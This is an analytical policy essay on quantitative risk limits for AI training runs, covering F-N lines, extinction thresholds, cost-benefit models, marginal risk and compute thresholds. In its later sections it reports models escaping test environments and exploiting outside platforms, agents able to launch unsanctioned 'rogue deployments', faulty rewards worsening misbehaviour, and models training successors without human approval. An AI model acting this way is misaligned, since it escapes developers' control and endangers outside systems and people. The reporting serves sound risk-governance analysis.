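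The proof is sound, but it relies on that last condition. A regulator can consider fairness separately, as HSE did by limiting each individual's risk as well as the risk of large accidents. Keeney's first assumptions also give a strange result for extinction. As Lathrop explains, they favour a small chance of a very large loss over a large chance of a smaller one when the expected loss is the same. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people would then be preferable to the certain death of 8 million. Many people would reject this, which suggests that a rule for sharing out ordinary risks is a poor guide to extinction.

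### An inconsistent verdict

An F-N line may produce contradictory results even when the regulator has chosen the right slope. Evans and Verlander (1997) raised this objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary systems and a limit of 1/N a year, which is far too lax for real use but makes the arithmetic easy.

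The first system has an accident that kills 10 people once in ten years on average. This frequency, 0.1 a year, is exactly the limit for 10 deaths. The second has an accident that kills 100 people once in 100 years on average, which is exactly the limit for 100 deaths. Both systems are just tolerable. If they are assessed together, the limit doubles to 2/N because there are two of them. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2. Accidents with 100 or more deaths have a frequency of 0.01 a year, which is 50% of the limit of 0.02.

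Neither system has changed, but together they appear to be well within the limit. The pair would still pass even if each system exceeded its own limit by 80%. If a regulator judged AI training runs this way, a developer might get two failing runs to pass by declaring them a single project.

The test can fail one plant and pass another with more expected deaths, because the result depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the line, or goes furthest above it. Under the same 1/N limit, a plant whose only possible accident kills 10 people and has a frequency of 0.11 a year fails, with 1.1 expected deaths a year. A second plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths and stay just below the line throughout. It would pass, although its expected deaths, found by adding F for every value of N from 1 to 1,000, come to about 7 a year, more than six times as many as the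 first plant's.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm instead. An analyst gives each possible accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's probability and adds up the results. The total for two systems together is the sum of their separate totals, so grouping the systems differently doesn't change the result. The scores can still give large accidents extra weight, but someone has to choose and defend that weight.

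If the method gives extinction a large enough score, the total depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which is the probability analysts know least about. F-N curves at least show separately how likely accidents of each size are, which may help explain why they remain in use despite the criticism. For AI, regulators could use the curve to display the risk and the total to compare or combine runs.

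### Extending the line to extinction

Extending an F-N line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit for human extinction, but the result depends heavily on which line is used. HSE's line, with a slope of −1, gives 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or about 1.3 × 10^-12 a year. A line through HSE's point with a slope of −2 is 0.5 divided by N squared, which gives about 8 × 10^-21 a year. The Dutch criterion gives about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year.

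The first figure amounts to one extinction in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The second is 160 million times smaller, solely because it uses a different slope. Regulators in two neighbouring countries chose different slopes for chemical works, where the choice usually changes the limit by a factor of ten or a hundred. When the limit is extrapolated from 50 deaths to 8 billion, the slope determines almost all of the result.

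HSE's point also came from a judgement about one industrial area in Essex. HSE warned that its criteria applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Those accidents are much more like a chemical explosion than human extinction is, so there is little reason to trust HSE's point for extinction.

The extrapolation also keeps the permitted harm from one site fixed at 0.01 expected deaths a year, however large the activity becomes. O'Donnell puts the number of major hazard sites in Britain at about 1,400, so if every one were exactly at the limit for a single type of accident, the country would be tolerating about 14 expected deaths a year. Because a technology used throughout the world is not equivalent to one of those sites, a regulator might reasonably allow it more expected deaths than a single chemical works, but the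 line doesn't show how many more.

Nobody could show that an activity met any of these limits either, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far larger than the probability the analysis was meant to establish. In practice, a limit of 8 × 10^-21 would prohibit anything with a conceivable route to extinction. Anyone who wants that prohibition should argue for it directly instead of deriving it from a risk limit for a chemical works.

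### Whether extinction is different in kind

The extrapolation counts extinction as 8 billion deaths and nothing more. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does the same in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he reasons that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. His calculation gives each death the same weight regardless of the size of the accident, as a slope of −1 does. That is enough for his purpose of showing that even a small reduction is worth the effort.

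But extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a post critical of much of the debate on AI risk, says that the lives at stake are, at most, all those that would be lived between the catastrophe and the sun burning out. If those lives count, N rises from 8 billion to an unknown and perhaps enormous number. If 100 times as many people as are alive now would otherwise live in the future, a slope of −1 would make the limit about 100 times lower, and a slope of −2 about 10,000 times lower.

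People disagree about whether those future lives should count. On one view, someone who never exists has lost nothing, so the harm falls on the people who die. On another, the loss of all future generations is most of what makes extinction bad. HSE listed the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations among the concerns with no agreed weighting, and it was considering effects much smaller than extinction.

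However much stricter the limit should be for larger accidents in general, there is a strong case for giving extinction a lower limit with its own justification, because nobody could correct that limit after it had failed. The regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft learned much of what they know from accidents, and they could tighten a limit that turned out to be too lax. Even a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, who could rebuild and take precautions against a repeat. This argument does not establish how low the limit for extinction should be.

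### Stuart Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, reasoned in an interview that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*).

The meltdown figure is lower than the nuclear goals. NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 1,000 times higher. Even the limit it suggested in 1986 for a large release of radioactivity, 1 in a million, is ten times higher. Russell may have had a stricter target in mind, but the figure has also varied. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's example as a 1 in a million risk of meltdown, with the same extinction limit of 1 in 100 million.

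The step from meltdown to extinction is also weak. Russell makes the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit but does not explain why. Applied to the NRC's actual benchmark, the same step would allow a yearly chance of extinction between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, or 8,000 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, which Russell would presumably reject. Even a rule that allowed the same expected deaths per year for accidents of every size would make the limit for extinction 8 million times stricter than the limit for a meltdown that killed 1,000 people.

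Russell has a better argument, which compares AI with asteroids instead of reactors. In December 2025 testimony before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. This comparison doesn't require adjusting a limit for small accidents to fit larger ones, because both risks are of extinction.

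A limit based on background risk still requires a decision about how much risk to add. Allowing a risk equal to that from asteroids would double the background. The NRC's safety goals are much stricter, allowing a nuclear plant to add only 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. Applied to a background of 1 in 100 million a year, that rule gives a limit of 1 in 100 billion a year. The fact that people can decide not to build an AI system, but have no choice about asteroids, could justify a stricter limit. AI may also bring many benefits, which asteroids do not, and this could justify a looser one.

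At a limit of 1 in 100 million, each person's yearly risk would be a tenth of the risk from lightning and a hundredth of what HSE called broadly acceptable. The expected death toll would be 80 a year worldwide. This limit is 8,000 times looser than the extension of HSE's line, but very strict compared with the risk some AI leaders estimate. Whitworth cites company heads who put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, with no period given. Russell concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100,000 times the limit, and the same risk spread over ten years is about a million times the limit.

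NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell has also asked governments to set "acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". According to *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, an AI system that impersonated a human once a month might be acceptable, while the limit for extinction would again be about 1 in 100 million a year. Separate limits avoid extending one line across every possible harm, but they still have to be consistent with one another.

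Dividing Russell's 1 in 100 million equally among the illustrative 20 runs a year gives a limit of 5 in 10 billion per run. This is 10,000 times stricter than the illustrative limit of 5 in a million for incidents with more than 50 deaths. But a line with a slope of −1 from the illustrative limit already falls to 5 in 10 billion at 500,000 deaths, so it would set a lower limit for an engineered pandemic that killed a million people than Russell would set for extinction. A straight line joining the two limits would have a slope of about −0.5, which gives large accidents less weight than their death tolls alone would justify. Anyone who believes that extinction deserves extra strictness would therefore have to lower Russell's figure or relax the limit for 50 deaths.

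## Whether expected benefits should raise the limit

A regulator could set the same risk limit however useful a model might be, or let the limit rise with the expected benefit. International standards support both approaches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so opportunities count as well as losses, while Guide 51 considers only the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI.

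### The case for each rule

The best argument for weighing benefits is that refusing a run can also lead to deaths. Suppose a run has a 10 in a million chance of causing an incident that kills 1,000 people, which is 0.01 expected deaths. This exceeds the illustrative limit of 5 in a million, so the run is refused. If the model would have produced a treatment that saves 100 people, the refusal leads to 10,000 times as many expected deaths as it prevents. The patients who miss out on the treatment did not consent to the refusal, just as the people exposed to the run's risk did not consent to the run. Medicines regulators already weigh benefits this way when they accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill.

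Consent is also the best argument for a fixed ceiling. A cancer patient who takes a dangerous drug bears the risk, gets the benefit, and can refuse the drug. A training run may endanger people all over the world who never agreed to it and can't move away, while much of the gain goes to the company's shareholders and customers. Adding up gains and losses across everyone hides this, because a large enough profit for one group can outweigh deaths in another. The company could offer compensation, but not to the people who died, and extinction would leave no survivors to receive it.

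A fixed ceiling is also harder to dispute than a limit that rises with expected benefits. The company that wants to start a run would normally estimate the run's benefits. Under a sliding limit, it could therefore argue for approval by claiming larger benefits as well as lower risk, and both estimates are uncertain.

Britain's HSE combined the two rules by setting a fixed upper limit and weighing costs against benefits below it (ALARP). Even the fixed limit reflected benefits indirectly, because HSE had based it on the risks of useful work. An AI regulator could likewise consider the technology's benefits once, when it sets the ceiling, and refuse to reconsider them for each run, but it would still have to decide how much they should count.

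### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He imagines a planner who decides how many years to run an advanced AI, aiming to maximise everyone's expected wellbeing. Each year the AI runs, it raises each person's consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of ending humanity. If people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever. Jones picked a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and says the 1% is made up.

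Whether expected benefits should raise the limit depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. Jones gives death a utility of zero and calibrates the rest of the function using the value that Americans place on their lives, which is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

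Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's average. With logarithmic utility, wellbeing is 6 + ln c, so every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 and wellbeing has no upper limit. A more curved function, with a coefficient of 2, gives 7 − 1/c, which also equals 6 today. Under this function, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above 7.

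Suppose the planner faces a single gamble in which humanity either dies out or becomes 55 times richer. With logarithmic utility, survival raises utility from 6 to 10, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 10 is more than 6, which means any extinction risk below 40% is acceptable. With the more curved function, utility rises only to 6.98, and the highest acceptable risk is 14%, which would barely increase even if the gamble offered unlimited wealth.

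| Increase in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14% |

In Jones's model the planner can stop at any time, which lowers the total risk. Running the AI for another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. If utility has a curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2%.

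If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on under any of these utility functions, because the growth rate is only five times the risk while a year of life is already worth six times yearly consumption. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk estimate changes the best decision from 40 years of AI to none. A regulator who used such a rule would need a much better risk estimate than anyone has.

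Jones also considers a one-off risk of extinction, in a world where consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. If AI raises that to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a curvature of 2 and 1.9% with a curvature of 3. Infinite wealth raises the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Medical progress has a much larger effect. If AI also halves the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits for curvatures of 2 and 3 rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra money does, so the planner accepts a much higher risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

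### A much lower estimate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over all important decisions. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows much faster, perhaps by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With that growth rate, and with future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year, their planner would accept a 45% risk with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5 and 0.00115% with a curvature of 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28%.)

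With a curvature of 2, Jones's figure of 4.9% is about 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the difference comes from the assumed value of life, which is unrelated to AI. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so for someone who spends $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year.

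Growiec and Prettner's model sets minimum consumption so far below today's level that, with a utility curvature of 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People in the model are therefore already so close to the maximum possible wellbeing that they have almost nothing to gain. If today's consumption is instead seven times the minimum, which matches Jones's value of life, the acceptable risk rises from 0.00115% to about 8%. The 0.00115% figure is therefore weak evidence for a strict limit.

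Growiec and Prettner also calculate how many years of 30% growth the planner would need in exchange for certain extinction afterward. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner would need about 196. The planner accepts certain extinction only because of discounting, which gives less weight to wellbeing the later it occurs. Many people would conclude that the method is flawed if it implies that humanity should accept extinction in 42 years.

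### From the whole technology to one run

Both models concern AI as a whole. Dividing Jones's 4.9% equally among the illustrative 200 runs gives an allowable extinction risk of about 2 in 10,000 per run, and dividing Growiec and Prettner's 0.00115% the same way gives about 6 in 100 million. The illustrative limit of 5 in a million lies between them, but it covers any incident with more than 50 deaths, not only extinction.

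Refusing one run would usually only delay the benefits of AI. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out both waiting until the risk falls and spending on safety, but his second model can be used to estimate roughly the loss from a delay. With a curvature of 2, postponing the 10% growth by a year reduces expected wellbeing by about 0.2%, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold rises to about 0.6 points. The online post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends his model to pauses and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

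This is a much stricter test than comparing AI with no AI, but it can still be looser than a per-run limit. A reduction of 0.2 percentage points is 2,000 in a million, 400 times the illustrative limit. Someone who accepts Jones's assumptions and thinks refusing a run would delay the whole boom by a year should find the illustrative limit far too strict.

There are good reasons to doubt those assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people would want a lower limit for extinction. His planner also gives everyone the same consumption, but poorer people have more to gain from growth and, as Jones points out, might be more willing to gamble. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice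 the average. In his first model, where the AI is worth running only while that value is below ten, the richer person would refuse to run it and the poorer one would want it to run, though the poorer person's choice makes sense only if the growth reaches them.

No such planner exists, either. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to risk extinction. Competition might also make them feel forced to gamble. A benefit-weighted limit set by an elected government would partly answer this objection, though most people exposed to the risk would live in other countries.

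### If rivals will train anyway

A developer can accept that the total risk is too high and still argue that its own run should go ahead. If rivals will train a similar model anyway, an attacker who can't use one model will use another, so another careful developer adds little marginal risk, which is the risk an activity adds to a chosen baseline. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can use this argument to justify running an AI company.

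If developers count only the marginal risk of their own runs, they can all stay within the limit while their combined risk far exceeds it. Suppose five companies are each considering a run that would produce a model that could help with a biological attack. The first such model creates a 1,000 in a million chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Each similar model after that adds only 1 in a million, because attackers already have an alternative. If each company assumes that the other four will proceed, each estimates its marginal risk at 1 in a million, which is within a limit of 5 in a million. All five train their models, and the total risk is 1,004 in a million. The five estimates add up to only 5 in a million because no company has counted the risk created by the first model.

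Comparing each run with the models that already exist would avoid this error. The first company to apply would have to count the full 1,000 in a million and would fail, so the others could not use its model as their baseline. But if a company outside the regulator's reach trained such a model first, every later applicant would pass.

The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker may need only one capable model, so a second adds little risk. But each AI system that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, even if a rival has an equally dangerous system.

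Supporters of marginal tests reply that an absolute limit may put less careful developers in the lead. Suppose the most careful of the five companies withdraws, and its safety research had been lowering the risk from the other four by 100 in a million. Its withdrawal removes its own risk of 1 in a million but raises the risk from the others by 100 in a million. The example could equally assume that competition from the careful company had been pushing its rivals to move faster and test less, in which case its withdrawal could reduce their risk by 100 in a million.

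The baseline is uncertain because rivals do not always go ahead. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that OpenAI also paused training runs for two weeks after a security incident. Neither delay shows that OpenAI would abandon a run permanently, but a company may be wrong to assume that its rivals will never stop.

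A developer that uses a marginal test has to measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If rivals would produce an equally good model a month later, the run's benefit is a month of earlier access. Counting all the medicines that AI might discover, but only the risk that one company adds, would bias the result in favour of almost any run.

### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses both marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's systems add beyond that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a way for the company to signal when it considers industry-wide risk unacceptable.

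Anthropic's February report rated the risks in its four categories from "very low" to "low". METR, an independent evaluator, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things.

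Most of the benefits on Anthropic's list come from being a leading company rather than from any one model. They include developing safety methods that competitors can copy, advising governments and publishing information about AI's dangers. The company also lists discounts for nonprofits and tools for biologists, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It counts only its own effects beyond those of the industry as a whole, which is roughly the baseline it uses for marginal risk.

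Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it may also be speeding up its rivals. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's, copy its ideas, or attract more investment because it has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic thinks faster progress could increase the risk by leaving less time for safety research and regulation, or reduce it by preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It doesn't know which effect is larger. But whether a careful company makes the world safer depends on how it affects its rivals, so the cost-benefit conclusion is much less certain than the low risk ratings suggest.

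By August, the company had raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". Mowshowitz reports that the company attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty. The August report still concluded that the company passed the test, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that this could change as its systems become more capable. The benefits the company claimed included delaying the release of its Mythos Preview model, refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses, supporting some safety laws, and disclosing its safety failures.

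Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for these but objects that it "cannot be objective" about whether its own work should continue. This is hard to check because the February report does not state how much risk the benefits would justify. A reader cannot tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would fail the test or whether it would take a 1 in 10 chance.

Anthropic has also said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company can hold this view and still continue development, since it may want everyone to slow down but expect little good from slowing down alone. A regulator, by contrast, can apply one limit to every developer under its authority, so none of them can use the others' runs as an excuse, and it can weigh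 the benefits without having a product to sell.

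## Defining the run and the harms counted against it

A regulator that limits the risk of each training run must be able to tell one run from another. A rocket launch is easy to identify because it has a date and a launch pad, but an AI model goes through several rounds of training, and several models may share some of them.

### From pretraining to release

During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the second stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers may also fine-tune the model by training it briefly on selected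 examples, or distil it by training another, usually smaller, model to imitate its outputs. Staff then use the model internally, and the company may later release it.

The number of runs can be ambiguous at every stage.

| Stage | One run could count as several | Several runs could count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Engineers stop, change the data and resume from saved weights | Networks of three sizes learn from the same data under one plan |
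| Reinforcement learning | Each new set of tasks is a separate computation | Three models branch from one pretrained network |
| Fine-tuning | Every customer's version has its own weights | A company updates the same product each week |
| Distillation | The smaller model has its own training | The company treats the smaller model as a compressed copy |
| Internal use and release | Each round of staff corrections changes the weights | New weights replace old ones under the same product name |

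The limit allows more total risk when the same work is counted as more runs. Suppose a company pretrains one network and then makes three models from it by reinforcement learning. The illustrative limit allows a total risk of 5 in a million if this counts as one run, and 20 in a million if it counts as four.

Counting only pretraining would miss much of what makes a model capable, though it would be simple. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reproduces figures Anthropic released in December for three successive versions of its Sonnet model. All three had a pretraining loss of 0.279, which means they were equally good at predicting text before later training. Their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The figures don't show whether the three models came from the same pretrained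 network. If they did, a rule that counted only pretraining would have treated them as one run and ignored the whole improvement.

A better unit is a training plan. The developer would describe the pretraining, the later training and the models it expects to produce, and the limit would apply to all of them together. Anything that went substantially beyond the plan would count as a new run. The plan would also need an expiry date, because a company that updates a model every week might otherwise never finish its run. Someone would still have to decide which changes are substantial. A month of reinforcement learning on computer hacking is a substantial change, but fine-tuning a model to fill in a hospital's forms probably isn't.

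### Harm before and after release

A model can do harm while it is still in training. This is unlikely during pretraining, when the network only predicts text, but reinforcement learning often gives a model tools and lets it act. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a mistake in how a task rewards the model can worsen its misbehaviour, and says that some recently reported incidents involved faulty training tasks. It is fair to count all of this harm against the decision to start the run, because the developer chose the tasks, tools and safeguards, and nobody else had to act for the harm to occur.

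Models can also cause harm during testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's own models escaped a test, the company asked the state to strengthen a frontier AI law it had opposed. Some of the models involved in incidents in 2026 had not yet been released, so a limit that started at release would have missed those incidents.

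Companies also use new models internally before making them public. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

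Harm from internal use should count against the run if the company plans to use the model internally, as it nearly always does. But using the model is a separate decision from training it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. A regulator could count the risk of the planned internal use when the run starts, then require a new decision if the company wants to give the model more access than it had planned.

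Theft and release both happen after training, but they count against the run for different reasons. METR argues that training is much less reversible than use, because a company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff using it, but thieves can steal the weights for as long as they exist. The company could delete the weights, but that would destroy a very expensive asset, and a thief might already have a copy. The run's risk should therefore include the risk of theft, given the security the company will have in place.

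After training a model, the company can test it before deciding whether to release it. A fair count of the training run's harms includes the risk that the company will release a dangerous model by mistake. Counting all the harm that a release might cause would assume that the company is certain to make that mistake.

For example, suppose a developer estimates the risk of an incident with more than 50 deaths at 0.5 in a million during training, 1 in a million from internal use and 1.5 in a million from theft. It also estimates a 10% chance that the model will turn out to be dangerous, in which case releasing it would carry a risk of 100 in a million. If the developer would release the model regardless, the release adds 10 in a million and the total is 13, which exceeds the illustrative limit of 5. If the developer's tests would stop nine out of ten dangerous releases, the release adds only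 1 in a million and the total is 4, which is within the limit. Whether the run meets the limit therefore depends on the reliability of tests that nobody has carried out yet.

### Helping to build the next model

A model that does almost no harm itself may still make a more dangerous successor possible. It can write the code for the next run, produce training data or score another model's answers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions. A model can contribute without being released. Mowshowitz reports that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

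A regulator could handle harm from a run's successors in at least three ways. It could count only the direct harm from the run's own model, including misuse and theft. It could count all foreseeable consequences, including harm from later models. Or it could attribute the harm to the last run that someone had a chance to refuse.

Suppose run A produces a model with a direct risk of 1 in a million. The model also makes run B possible. B has a 20% chance of going ahead and, if it does, a direct risk of 500 in a million, so its expected risk is 100 in a million. The table shows the risk charged to A, in millionths, depending on whether people have to approve B or A's model could carry it out without permission.

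| Rule | People must approve B | A's model could carry out B by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm only | 1 | 1 |
| All foreseeable consequences | 101 | 101 |
| Final step | 1 | 101 |

Counting only direct harm is easiest for the assessor, who doesn't have to predict what anyone will build next. But it fails badly when the model trains its own successor, because A passes easily and nobody ever applies to start B.

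Counting all foreseeable consequences against a run would catch A in both cases, but this approach has no obvious stopping point, because developers use what they learn from nearly every model to build the next. It also counts some harm twice. If both runs went ahead, the regulator would have counted 101 in a million against A and 500 against B, although their combined risk is about 501.

The final-step rule avoids the double counting and counts the harm against the run whose refusal can still prevent it. I expect developers to prefer it to the foreseeable-consequences rule, because it doesn't count the harms of every possible later model against an early run. But it works only if someone can refuse B. By the time B is checked, the company may have spent heavily on preparing for it, or a developer outside the regulator's reach may have copied the method. If the check on B fails 10% of the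 time, a tenth of the expected 100 in a million should count against A. That raises A's total to 11 in a million, more than twice the illustrative limit. For A to pass, the check on B would have to work at least 96% of the time.

These calculations need an estimate of how much one model contributed to the next, and outsiders have little evidence on which to base one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

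Some lawmakers would regulate the successor problem separately rather than count it against individual runs. California's November recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds it as a category of catastrophic risk. Such a cap would directly address the case where A's model could carry out B by itself, but not the more ordinary case where people use A's model to help them build B.

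### Compute as the boundary

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. If pretraining takes 6 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10^25, the model is below the threshold. A later modification that takes another 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it.

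Adding the stages together solves part of the counting problem, but how to count models that share their training is less clear. If three models each add 5 × 10^24 operations to the same 9 × 10^25 of pretraining, each stays below 10^26, though the company has used 1.05 × 10^26 in total. Distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate a larger model's outputs, is even harder to count, because Orrick's list covers work on the new model itself and doesn't mention the computation that went into the larger one. A rule could count the computation behind every earlier model that supplied training data, but AI-written text is now so common that such a rule might cover nearly every new model.

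A more serious problem with the figure of 10^26 is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, and in many cases considerably less, according to the company's disclosure in December. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure only describes "most" models.

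If a per-run limit applied only above 10^26 operations, most of these models would not have needed a risk estimate. If 150 of the illustrative 200 runs fell below that threshold, the limit would cap the combined risk of the other 50 at about 1 in 4,000 but would not limit the risk from those 150.

SB 53 is less exposed to this problem because it regulates developers as well as models. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that New York's RAISE Act also uses. But the law would not cover a company that never crossed that threshold, however capable its models were. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without crossing it in any single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists choices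 that California still has to make, including which companies such policies should cover.

Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison because it shows that many of its own models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but a revenue test can address much of it. SB 53 already classifies large developers as those with revenues above $500 million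 a year.

Lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every six months, a tenfold cut would last about 20 months before equally capable models fell below the threshold again. National Law Review reports that California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, which may be too slow.

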